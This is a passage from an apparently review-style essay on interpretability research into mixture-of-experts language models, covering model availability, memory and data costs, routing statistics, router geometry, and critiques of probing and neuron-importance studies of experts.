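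Many of the new studies are small. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) covers one model and one set of prompts, and doesn't intervene on any expert. Lu and colleagues tested two models, and Hu and colleagues tested three. Herbst and colleagues compared 12, including the dense models they used as a baseline. By late 2026, experts were no longer neglected, but few findings about them had been repeated across many models.

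### Open models

Researchers developed most of the methods in the table on small dense models that anyone could download. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023, along with their training data and many training checkpoints. Comparably convenient open MoE models came later. The table below lists memory at two bytes per parameter, the usual 16-bit format, and excludes the extra memory needed to run the model.

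| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (dense) | 2019 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 GB |
| Pythia-6.9B (dense) | 2023 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 14 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 94 GB |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | September 2024 | 7 | 1 | 14 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 30.5 | 3.3 | 61 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 | 3.6 | 42 GB |
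| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2026 | 26 | 4 | 52 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 | 17 | 794 GB |

These dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay the shortage of models could explain. Gurnee and colleagues published sparse probing in May 2023, and Herbst and colleagues applied it to experts 35 months later, in April 2026. That was 28 months after the release of Mixtral and 19 months after OLMoE, which fits on a single ordinary research chip and has public training data. Activation patching took 52 months to be applied to experts, 30 of them after Mixtral and 21 after OLMoE. The lack of a suitable model could account for about half of each delay if researchers needed one as small and open as OLMoE, but much less if Mixtral was good enough.

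There is some evidence that the older models were good enough for studying experts. Hu and colleagues' January 2026 study used Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE 16B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, all public by the spring of 2024, and Lu and colleagues used Mixtral as one of their two models. Somebody could have run Hu and colleagues' experiments well over a year earlier, so a lack of models can't be the whole explanation for the lag.

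Researchers' habit of studying the same few models may have prolonged the delay after 2023, though no study has measured this effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the most studied models to the fruit flies and mice of biology. Working on the same models lets researchers check each other's results and reuse their tools. An ideal model would be open, require little compute and be representative of other systems, with public training data and several copies trained from different random starting points. According to the review, researchers have mostly used models that meet only some of these conditions, such as GPT-2. A newer model may be more typical of current systems, but researchers who switch to it may have to work without the published neuron labels, dictionaries and years of earlier results available for the old one.

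There are now enough open models for basic work on experts, but controlled comparisons are still difficult. Lu and colleagues found that one expert made a distinctive contribution to factual recall in Qwen3-30B-A3B but that the corresponding expert in Mixtral did not. They couldn't say why, because the two models differ in their number of experts, tokenizer, training data and training method. Separating these causes would require models that differ only in the feature under study, and popular open models rarely come in such pairs.

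### Software and public dictionaries

Tools for building attribution graphs are still behind. Draye and colleagues tested their 2026 library only on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both dense models. To their knowledge, it is the first open-source implementation to train cross-layer transcoders on a model with a billion parameters. Several earlier libraries were limited to models about the size of GPT-2. Draye and colleagues also note that companies such as Anthropic don't release their frameworks. Open tools had only just reached small dense models in March 2026, so it isn't surprising that attribution graphs for experts came even later.

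The design of these tools is another obstacle. A researcher could train a transcoder on a whole MoE layer as if it were one FFN, but the resulting features wouldn't show what each expert did. A tool for studying experts has to record which experts the router sent each token to.

It is harder to judge how much delay came from gaps in MoE support in general-purpose libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight, which let researchers read and change a model's activations. Dedicated support would save work, but it isn't essential. Hu and colleagues, for example, adjusted the router's output with hooks, small functions that intercept part of a model's computation while it runs. Ordinary deep-learning software already supports hooks. Missing software was therefore probably a minor obstacle to probing, labelling and simple interventions, but a serious one for attribution graphs, where it still matters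 in late 2026.

Ready-made dictionaries also make dense models more attractive to study. Shabalin and Piotrowski used public transcoders for their comparison with neurons, and all of these were for dense models. Other researchers can build on the same dictionaries, so each release makes later studies of dense models easier. Shabalin and Piotrowski's choice is only indirect evidence that dictionaries for MoE models are scarce, because they may have had other reasons to choose dense models.

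Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can attach an SAE to nearly any activation, including the residual stream. A residual-stream SAE works in much the same way for a dense model and an MoE model, but it reveals little about any single expert because the residual stream mixes the outputs of all the selected experts.

### Models whose architecture is secret

Secrecy makes it hard to say how much interpretability work companies have done on MoE models. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture in its 2023 technical report, and a year later OpenAI researchers described a dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4's activations. If GPT-4 is an MoE model, this was a large interpretability study of an MoE model, though outsiders couldn't recognize it as such. It still wouldn't count as a study of experts, because the dictionary described the residual stream.

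The same uncertainty still applies in 2026 whenever a company interprets a model without publishing its architecture, so the public record may understate what companies know about experts. But this uncertainty can't explain why researchers elsewhere took so long to study Mixtral, whose weights and architecture were public.

### Memory and data

An MoE model saves computation but not memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 in total. Each expert has 768 neurons and about 4.7 million weights, so the experts hold 29 billion weights in total, which take up 58 GB in 16-bit format. For each token, the model runs 8 experts per layer, or 384 in total, which take up only 3.6 GB.

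Loading only the experts that a study's passages need would save little memory. If routing were random and even, an expert would have a 93.75% chance of going unused on a given token, but only a 0.16% chance (0.9375 to the power of 100) of going unused throughout a 100-token passage. On average, fewer than one of the 128 experts in each layer would be idle. Real routing is neither random nor even, so more of them would be idle, but a study using thousands of varied passages would still need nearly all the experts in memory.

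This was a barrier with Mixtral, which doesn't fit on one 80 GB chip in 16-bit format. It is much less of a barrier with OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which do fit. OpenAI also distributes gpt-oss-20b in a compressed format that takes up far less than the 42 GB in the table. Memory is still a barrier for the largest open models. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses only 17 billion parameters per token, but its weights alone would need ten 80 GB chips. Zhang and colleagues say that locating causes in fine detail takes a prohibitive amount of computation in models above 100 billion parameters, so very large dense models are hard to study too.

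A less obvious difficulty is that studying an expert takes more data. With 8 of 128 experts active for each token, an average expert processes 6.25% of tokens, so a researcher needs 16 times as much text to collect a given number of activations from it as from a layer that processes every token. Herbst and colleagues began with 5,000 labelled tokens for each concept and kept only those that the router sent to the expert they were testing. For an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, this would leave about 312 tokens, 234 for training the probe and 78 for testing it.

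Uneven routing makes the problem worse for many experts. In Chen and Yao's Wikipedia test, the less-used half of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received 11.2% of the routing. An average expert in this half therefore received 0.7% of tokens, or 35 out of 5,000. A researcher can choose text that suits a particular expert, but only after finding out what kind of text is routed to it.

Dictionaries need far more data than probes do. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activation vectors for a layer of 512 neurons, fewer than one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has. Collecting that many vectors for an average expert would require 128 billion tokens of text. The same text would serve all the experts in a layer, but storing their neuron activations would take about 1,600 terabytes per layer. Some dictionaries need less data. Draye and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million tokens, which would give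 an average expert about 19 million activations.

The number of experts adds to the computation. Herbst and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 58 concepts, at each of seven values of $m$, on every expert in every layer. This takes about 2.5 million probes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with about 15,000 for a dense model with 36 layers. Each probe is tiny, though, so the added computation is less than one might expect.

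Lu and colleagues patched whole layers to find the most important one, then tested single experts only in that layer. They acknowledge that they may have missed important experts in other layers. Testing every active expert at the final token would take 384 runs per prompt instead of 48, but the prompts are short and each run predicts only one token.

Cost is an especially weak explanation for the delay in labelling experts. Bills and colleagues labelled 307,200 neurons in 2023, 50 times the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Finding good examples for an expert takes more text than for a neuron, but a project on that scale could have covered all 256 experts in Mixtral.

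## Counting which tokens go to which expert

Counting routing decisions is the oldest way to study experts, and among the cheapest. A researcher takes text sorted by subject, language or source, runs it through the model, and notes which $k$ experts the router selects for each token in each layer. The result is a table of shares:

$$p_{i\mid d} = \frac{\text{tokens of type } d \text{ that reach expert } i}{\text{all tokens of type } d}.$$

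If a router ignored the type of text and spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive $k/E$ of the tokens. In OLMoE, which uses eight of 64 experts per layer, that is 12.5%. An expert that received 30% of the tokens in computer code would have 2.4 times its even share.

The even split is not always the right comparison, though. An expert that receives 25% of legal tokens and 25% of medical tokens is heavily used, but no more for law than for medicine. Herbst and colleagues therefore compare each expert with the average for its layer, so an expert scores zero if it receives the same mix of token types as the layer as a whole.

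Some studies also need a cutoff to classify experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) looks at the experts that the router selects most often for a language and classifies an expert as exclusive to that language if the language dominates its routing frequency. If French accounts for 60% of an expert's total routing frequency, the expert is exclusive to French at a cutoff of 50% but shared at a cutoff of 70%.

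### The early counts

Lewis and colleagues included a small table of this kind in *BASE Layers* (2021), a paper about making MoE models simpler to train. For each expert, the table lists the five tokens that most often came just before the tokens sent to that expert. Zoph and colleagues (2022) and Jiang and colleagues (2024), who developed the ST-MoE and Mixtral models, also counted how often particular tokens went to particular experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, all three groups struggled to find clear patterns.

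Mixtral's developers also sorted text by its source in the Pile, a large public text collection, and reported no obvious pattern in which experts received which topics. When Lasy and colleagues repeated the count in 2026, each expert's mix of sources still roughly matched that of the whole Pile.

Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns by topic, language and task in their own model, OpenMoE. According to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), they found no coherent pattern at that level, but some experts favoured low-level categories such as special characters or auxiliary verbs. Xue and colleagues concluded that routing depends mainly on the token itself, regardless of context, and that these assignments become fixed early in training.

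Later in 2024, OLMoE's developers reported that experts in their model did specialize in domains, such as code or scientific papers, as well as in particular vocabulary.

### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, because different subjects use different words. Suppose an expert receives 60% of all digits and 5% of all other tokens, regardless of context. If digits make up 20% of the tokens in a mathematics text, the expert receives 16% of the text's tokens. If digits make up 2% of a news article, the expert receives about 6%. Counting by subject would make the expert look strongly specialized in mathematics, even though the router only distinguishes digits from other tokens.

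The models also differ in ways that could change the result. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, so many subjects have to share each one. Olson and colleagues suggest that models with 8 to 32 experts may have had too few to divide the work finely. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suspect that Mixtral's result comes from its experts having started as copies of a single trained FFN. No controlled experiment has tested either explanation.

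Load balancing could also affect which tokens go to which expert. If training balances the load within small batches of text, each batch contains only a few subjects, and the penalty for uneven load pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained this way used the same experts for different subjects, while balancing over larger batches preserved some specialization.

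The effect of context on routing also depends on the layer. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used for it. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer but less in later ones. The researchers believe that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model was undertrained, though they didn't test this.

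Lasy and colleagues measured how much of the routing the token alone predicts. They counted which experts each vocabulary entry usually went to, then used the counts to predict the router's choices on new text. They compared this with predictions from pairs of neighbouring tokens, and from SAE features of the residual stream, which also carry information about context.

| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE, layer 11 (F1) | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 (F1) |
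|---|---|---|
| The token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| The token and the one before it | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

Both models use one-eighth of their experts per token, so predicting "selected" for every expert would score about 0.22. Predicting from the token does only slightly better than that in gpt-oss-20b, but in OLMoE it achieves more than half of the attainable score. It is therefore roughly accurate to say that routing follows the token in OLMoE, but not in gpt-oss-20b, and a single argument about MoE models in general was unlikely to settle the question.

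### Does meaning affect routing?

Olson and colleagues designed two tests to separate meaning from spelling. The first used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as with "carry" in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The second changed one word in a sentence, for example replacing "glorious" with "splendid" (similar meaning) or "notable" (different meaning).

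In each case they counted the experts, $o$, that the router selected for both versions of the word, and corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/E}{k - k^2/E}.$$

Two random draws of $k$ experts from $E$ share $k^2/E$ experts on average, so a score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical choices. In all six models, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, the overlap was higher when the meaning was the same (p < 0.001). The difference was clearest in the middle layers and tended to be larger in bigger models.

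But the effect is small. The average differences that Olson and colleagues plot reach only about 0.06, which for DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256 routed experts, would be less than half an expert out of eight. The prompts also asked the model to define the word, which may make its meaning more prominent than in ordinary text. And two sentences that use a word in the same sense may be similar in other ways, such as their subject. The results are good evidence that routing doesn't depend only on spelling, but they don't show how much it depends on meaning.

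*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* makes a stronger claim against token-based routing. It splits each token's vector into a part that determines the router's scores and a part that has no effect on them. In six MoE architectures, information about the token's language, position and identity was mainly in the second part. The same token, such as a colon, took different routes through the layers depending on its function, and tokens with similar functions took similar routes across languages.

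This seems to conflict with the finding that tokens predict routing fairly well in OLMoE. Both results could be right if a token usually has the same function wherever it appears, because its identity would then predict the routing without directly causing it.

### Experts that serve every subject

If experts divided the work by subject, questions about mathematics and law would go to different ones. *The Illusion of Specialization* compared nine MMLU subject areas in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each area and layer, the researchers averaged the routing weights and listed the top $k$ experts. They then scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models. With lists of eight, sharing seven experts gives 0.78 and sharing all eight gives 1, so most pairs of subjects had nearly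 the same list. Two random lists in OLMoE would score about 0.07.

The researchers call the most consistent of these experts a "standing committee", which usually has one to five members per layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, compared with 6.25% under an even split. In OLMoE and Qwen3, question marks, question words such as "which" and "what", and common words such as "the" and "in" repeatedly went to committee members regardless of subject, while technical terms were spread across many other experts.

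These figures probably overstate how much the subjects share, because the researchers by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end in a similar way, the router handles nearly the same token in the same role each time. The last position is likely to be a special case, because four experts could hardly take 70% of the weight on all text in a model whose training penalizes uneven loads. A committee found at that position may consist of experts that specialize in the ends of multiple-choice questions.

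The paper's follow-up tests also suggest that the committee is less permanent than its name implies. The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small groups of experts with a large share of the weight, but they were mostly different experts. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, only eight of the 32 committee members from MMLU reappeared, assuming that both tables number the layers the same way. About one would be expected by chance. Reducing the number of active experts in OLMoE from eight to six also replaced about 60% of the committee.

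So a few experts seem to be used for many subjects, and Wang and colleagues note similar findings by Hu and colleagues, among others. But each kind of text may have its own group of busy experts, and there is less evidence for one group that is busy on every kind of text.

### Why similar tokens reach similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns come from how the model arranges tokens in its vector space, and that the router adds little of its own. Their argument starts from the router's simplicity:

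1. Written as a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, the router turns a token's vector $x$, often called its hidden state, into the scores $Px$.
2. The scores of two tokens therefore differ by $P(x_1 - x_2)$. If the two vectors are close, this difference has to be small.
3. How small depends on which directions the router responds to. Let $\Pi_r$ keep only the $r$ directions that account for most of the size of real hidden states. Then

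$$\lVert Px_1 - Px_2\rVert \le \lVert P\,\Pi_r\rVert\,\lVert \Pi_r(x_1-x_2)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(x_1-x_2)\rVert,$$

where the last term is usually negligible.

4. The router selects experts from the scores alone, so tokens with similar hidden states will usually get the same experts.

Vectors can get the same router scores even when they are far apart. For example, if vectors have three entries, and expert A's score is the first entry and expert B's is the second, then (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) get identical scores because the third entry isn't used. In real routers, too, most directions don't change the scores. The router in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 rows for a vector of 2,048 numbers, so at least 1,792 independent directions have no effect.

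Tokens with similar scores can still go to different experts when two experts are nearly tied at the cutoff. For example, the vectors (1.01, 1, 0) and (1, 1.01, 0) are almost the same, but if the layer runs only one expert, the first goes to A and the second to B.

Measurements on five models fit the argument. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens from 16 web documents and found that tokens with close hidden states always had close scores, while tokens with distant hidden states sometimes did too. The pattern was much the same for whole passages. A passage of web text and a passage of mathematics had less similar hidden states than two passages from the same source, which would explain why OLMoE's developers saw different experts active in different domains. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert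 use, but their plots include distant tokens with similar scores, so it is not necessary.

If this account is right, explaining the routing requires explaining hidden states, which researchers have not managed to do even for dense models. Wang and colleagues give three examples of routing that is far from what a person would expect.

Wang and colleagues took 30 competition math problems, with solutions written by 60 different models, and recorded which experts three MoE models used on each solution. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems written by the same model. Writing style apparently affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

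In the second example, they gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, such as the same mathematics problem with instructions to solve it in different languages. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. As it wrote its answers, the two sets of experts sometimes stayed similar and sometimes diverged sharply, and nothing in the prompts indicated which would happen.

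In the third example, the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The overlap disappeared as the model wrote its answer. Wang and colleagues think the late layers were already preparing the standard opening of a gpt-oss response, which is the same for every prompt. Removing the markers that format the text as a chat reduced the overlap, and a model not trained to reason at length showed no comparable effect.

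This is a problem for any study that counts only prompt tokens, including the MMLU analysis of standing committees. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU questions are under 100 tokens long, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in response.

### How training aligns routers with their experts

The geometric argument takes the router's matrix as given. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain where it comes from. When training adjusts an expert's router vector $r_i$ (its row of $P$) after a token, the chain rule makes the adjustment a multiple of $x$:

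$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,j}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,j}\, x.$$

The second equation is for $w_{i,j}$, the input weights of neuron $j$ in the same expert. Both adjustments point along $x$ and differ only in the multipliers $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,j}$. An expert that the router doesn't select gets no adjustment from that token, apart from any due to load balancing. Over many tokens, the router vector and the expert's input weights each become a weighted sum of the inputs that reached that expert.

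A token with a high score for an expert should therefore also produce a strong response inside it. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three models, higher router scores went with larger values at the inputs to the selected expert's neurons. The expert also appears to use this information. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing the router's direction from the selected experts' inputs, without changing the selection or the weights, raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction.

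They also replaced the learned router with a running average. In this version, each expert's router vector is simply the average of the hidden states it has received, updated at every step, and tokens go to the experts whose averages they most resemble, after a small correction for load. Ahrac and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters this way on 50 billion tokens:

| Router | Perplexity in training | Excess load on the busiest expert |
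|---|---|---|
| Learned, with a load-balancing penalty | 15.09 | 52.6% |
| Learned, with a bias for each expert | 15.01 | 8.4% |
| Running average | 15.40 | 3.7% |

Routing by the running average gave a perplexity only 2.6% higher than the best learned router. The average of the tokens sent to each expert therefore captures most of what a router learns, at least in a model of this size. The learned router did noticeably better on rare tokens and on tokens that fell between two experts' averages.

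Ahrac and colleagues also argue that the load-balancing penalty damages this alignment because it adjusts every router vector on every token, including the vectors of unselected experts. In two models trained from the same starting point, the average cosine similarity between router vectors in three layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias method. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way.) The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the load-balancing penalty, since the model trained with it also had a second penalty on the size of the router's scores.

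Higher similarity between router vectors doesn't necessarily mean worse routing, either. If all router vectors contain the same component, it adds the same amount to every expert's score. Scores of 12 and 11 lead to the same selection, and the same softmax weights, as scores of 2 and 1. Wang and colleagues use this fact in a simplified model where every hidden state is a shared vector plus an individual part. They show that balancing the load pushes the router to give all experts equal scores for the shared vector. Routing depends on the size of the differences between the router vectors, which cosine similarity alone doesn't measure.

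### From inputs to function

Counts show which inputs reach an expert, and the alignment between routers and experts makes these counts more informative. An expert's input weights are built up from the tokens it received in training, so a good description of those tokens also describes what shaped the expert.

Counting the tokens an expert receives still doesn't describe what the expert computes. Two experts could receive the same punctuation marks, and one might use them to predict a capital letter while the other keeps track of open brackets. An expert that receives varied tokens might also apply the same operation to all of them. Lasy and colleagues propose that experts typically handle several unrelated kinds of input. If so, a count by subject wouldn't separate them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that different domains rely on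 different neurons within the same expert, to a degree that routing alone can't produce.

A model can also work well without a readable division of inputs. Olson and colleagues cite several studies in which MoE models with random routing performed about as well as models with the usual learned routers. An expert in such a model can be useful even though it receives inputs regardless of their meaning.

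### Did the early results discourage further work?

The discouraging counts of 2021 to 2024 may have delayed the study of experts, though the researchers don't quite say so. Olson and colleagues write that research on expert specialization is sparse and that the available studies show little evidence of specialization by meaning, but they don't say that one caused the other. Lasy and colleagues blame the poor results on the assumption that each expert has one domain, and treat those results as a reason to try a different method.

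The idea that others gave up is therefore an inference. It is somewhat plausible because Mixtral was an obvious model to study in 2024 and its developers had reported no clear pattern by topic. A researcher choosing a project could reasonably have concluded that experts had no interpretable roles, although the count had tested only whether experts divided text by source.

The dates weaken the case that Mixtral's count discouraged research on experts. Mixtral's developers published the count in January 2024, and OLMoE's developers published a prominent contrary result, specialization by domain, about eight months later, in September. The first version of Olson and colleagues' paper followed in February 2025. Discouragement from Mixtral also can't explain why so few people probed or patched experts before 2024.

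Another possibility is that most of the people counting tokens were not trying to interpret the model. Wang and colleagues observe that developers monitor specialization mainly to make sure that their experts haven't become copies of one another. A table showing that experts receive different tokens is enough for that purpose, so a developer who has one has little reason to ask what each expert does.

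## Comparing neurons inside experts with neurons in dense models

An expert's neurons determine what it does with the tokens it receives. If most of them responded to a single concept each, the expert might be simple enough to describe. Herbst and colleagues compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense FFNs and concluded that researchers can move from analyzing neurons to analyzing experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* also starts from neurons but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that expert boundaries hide much of the model's organization.

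### The probing experiment

Herbst and colleagues used sparse probing on six MoE models and six dense ones. Their 58 concepts cover 16 parts of speech, 20 features of computer code, 12 features of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token consists only of digits. For each concept they did the following:

1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half with the property and half without it.
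2. In an MoE model, they kept for each expert only the tokens that the router had sent there.
3. They trained probes on 75% of the remaining tokens and calculated F1 on the other 25%, for seven values of $m$ from 1 to 64.
4. They repeated this for every layer of a dense model and every expert in every layer of an MoE model, and kept only the best score for each concept and each $m$.

They kept the best score so that neither kind of model would do badly just because they had looked in the wrong layer. That score is an upper limit on how well $m$ neurons can detect the concept anywhere in the model.

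With one neuron ($m=1$), the MoE models often had near-perfect scores, while the dense models scored poorly. This was the widest gap, as one would expect if dense models spread a concept over several neurons. Nearly every concept in all four categories scored higher in the MoE models, and scores varied less between concepts.

Most of these comparisons paired models that use about the same number of parameters per token, so the MoE model had many more in total. To check whether total size explained the gap, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about seven billion parameters, but OLMo-7B uses seven times as many per token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher. Among the MoE models, scores rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, the least sparse of the six, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues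 conclude that sparse routing reduces superposition, as earlier work on toy models had suggested.

### Could the method produce the gap?

Two features of the design could raise the MoE scores even if expert neurons were no cleaner than dense ones. These objections and the accompanying calculations are inferences from the published method, not taken from another paper.

One difference is the number of candidates each score is chosen from. For most of the dense models, the score is the best of 26 to 36 layers, while an MoE model's score is the best of hundreds or thousands of experts. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens, so its score is noisier, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

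| Model | k/E | Candidates per concept | Test tokens per candidate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 layers | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 256 experts | 313 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 experts | 156 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9.4% | about 1,800 experts | 117 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.3% | about 2,900 experts | 78 |
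| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 experts | 78 |

Suppose every probe in both kinds of model has a true accuracy of 80%. The best of 36 probes, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would typically score about 82% through luck alone. The best of 6,144 probes, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 95%. These estimates assume that the probes' errors are independent and that Herbst and colleagues chose the best probe using the same test tokens they report, since they describe no third set of tokens for choosing it. Real probes make similar mistakes, so the effect of luck is probably smaller.

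The table also shows that the sparser MoE models have more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, so we can't tell how much of the trend across the six models comes from sparse routing and how much from a larger, noisier search. The comparison with OLMo-7B has the same weakness, because matching total parameters doesn't make the searches equal. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons in 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 in 32 layers.

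The other feature is the router's filtering, which can change the mix of tokens that the probe classifies. Half of the original 5,000 tokens have the property, so a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. Suppose an expert receives 30% of the tokens with the property and 3% of those without it. It then has 750 positive tokens and 75 negative ones, and always answering "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. This score is near-perfect at $m=1$ and has little room to rise at $m=64$. Herbst and colleagues take that pattern as a sign of single-concept neurons, but here it can occur even if no neuron detects the property.

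Such lopsided routing is quite likely for these concepts. Many of them, such as digits, punctuation and capital letters, depend mostly on the token itself, which also predicts much of the routing in OLMoE. Keeping only the best expert would also favour experts for which the router has already separated most of the tokens by concept.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. They deliberately exclude tokens that are not routed to an expert because they want to measure what the expert represents when it runs. This is sensible for interpreting a neuron whose expert is already known, but it makes the scores poor evidence that training gave the neurons fewer concepts to represent. In the appendices on the probing experiment, they add more pairs of models and list the concepts, but they report no correction for the number of candidates, the filtering, or the resulting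 mix of tokens.

Several controls would help. Researchers could probe a dense model on the same tokens that an MoE router sent to one expert. They could choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. They could also compare routed experts with the shared experts in ERNIE and GLM, which receive every token but belong to the same trained model.

### From clean neurons to a coherent expert

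Herbst and colleagues use the probing result to justify studying whole experts. They argue that if an expert consists mostly of single-concept neurons, and the router sends it only related tokens, then the expert as a whole should perform one describable task. They call this "modular monosemanticity". They don't claim experts are entirely monosemantic, and expect some superposition to remain, perhaps also between experts.

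However, the probes don't show that most neurons in an expert are clean. They select one neuron for each of 58 concepts at $m=1$, so those results cover at most 58 of the 4.7 million expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even those neurons may respond mainly to other things, as neurons in dense models did in Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases.

Having neurons that each respond to exactly one concept would not be enough either, because an expert could have 768 such neurons whose concepts are unrelated. The argument therefore depends mostly on the router sending each expert related tokens, which is doubtful if Lasy and colleagues are right that experts typically handle several unrelated kinds of input.

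### Which neurons matter for each kind of text

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* uses a different approach. The researchers scored how much each neuron contributes on a given kind of text, without asking what concept it represents. For neuron $j$ in expert $i$ and a set of tokens $D$, the importance score is

$$I_{i,j}(D) = \Big(\sum_{x \in D} \big[g_i(x)\,h_{i,j}(x)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert u_{i,j} \rVert,$$

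where $g_i(x)$ is the routing weight (zero if the router didn't select the expert), $h_{i,j}(x)$ is the neuron's value, and $u_{i,j}$ is its column in the expert's down matrix. The score measures the size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, accumulated over the text. Frequent use counts as well as strong activity. If two neurons have columns of length 1 and routing weights of 0.5, a neuron with a value of 2 on 100 tokens scores 10, while one with a value of 8 on four tokens scores 8.

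The researchers applied this to six MoE models and nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both free text and multiple-choice questions, plus code. They split the documents of each kind in half. For each half, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer (8,192 per layer in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), then measured how many neurons two selections had in common. Two random selections would share 6.25% of their neurons on average.

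Selections from two halves of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model, compared with 15–24% for selections from different kinds of text. Frequency of use explains some of the difference, but a gap of 27 to 40 percentage points remained after the researchers divided out how many tokens each expert received.

Vocabulary doesn't explain most of the gap either. When the comparison was limited to the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in all the text samples (9–16% of token positions), the gap was still 74–91% of its original size, so different neurons matter for the same token in different contexts.

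These groups may not correspond to subjects, though. Across all the selection sizes tested, the free-text and multiple-choice versions of the same subject shared about 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two halves of the same version. The format of the text therefore strongly affects which neurons are selected. The two halves also came from the same datasets, so the neurons may partly reflect a dataset's style.

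To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers removed the top 10% for each kind of text. Removing the neurons for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, while removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any of the nine tests. This is strong evidence that the score finds important neurons, but weaker evidence that they are specialized. The researchers tested each model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons, so a model that could no longer write code might have lost most of its other abilities too.

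### How much expert boundaries hide

The important neurons are concentrated in a small share of the experts. At the same selection size, about a tenth of the experts held between 42% (Qwen1.5-MoE) and 74% (Qwen3.6) of the neurons selected for a given kind of text. But this could simply mean that the same few experts are important for every kind of text.

To find out, the researchers looked at exclusive neurons, meaning those selected for only one of the nine kinds of text. They called an expert enriched for, say, mathematics if mathematics accounted for a larger share of the exclusive neurons in that expert than in the layer as a whole, by more than chance would explain. If mathematics has 10% of the layer's exclusive neurons but 30% of one expert's, that expert is enriched threefold. Enriched experts made up 13–23% of all experts but held 66–83% of the exclusive neurons. (The paper's introduction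 gives a slightly lower range, 63–83%.)

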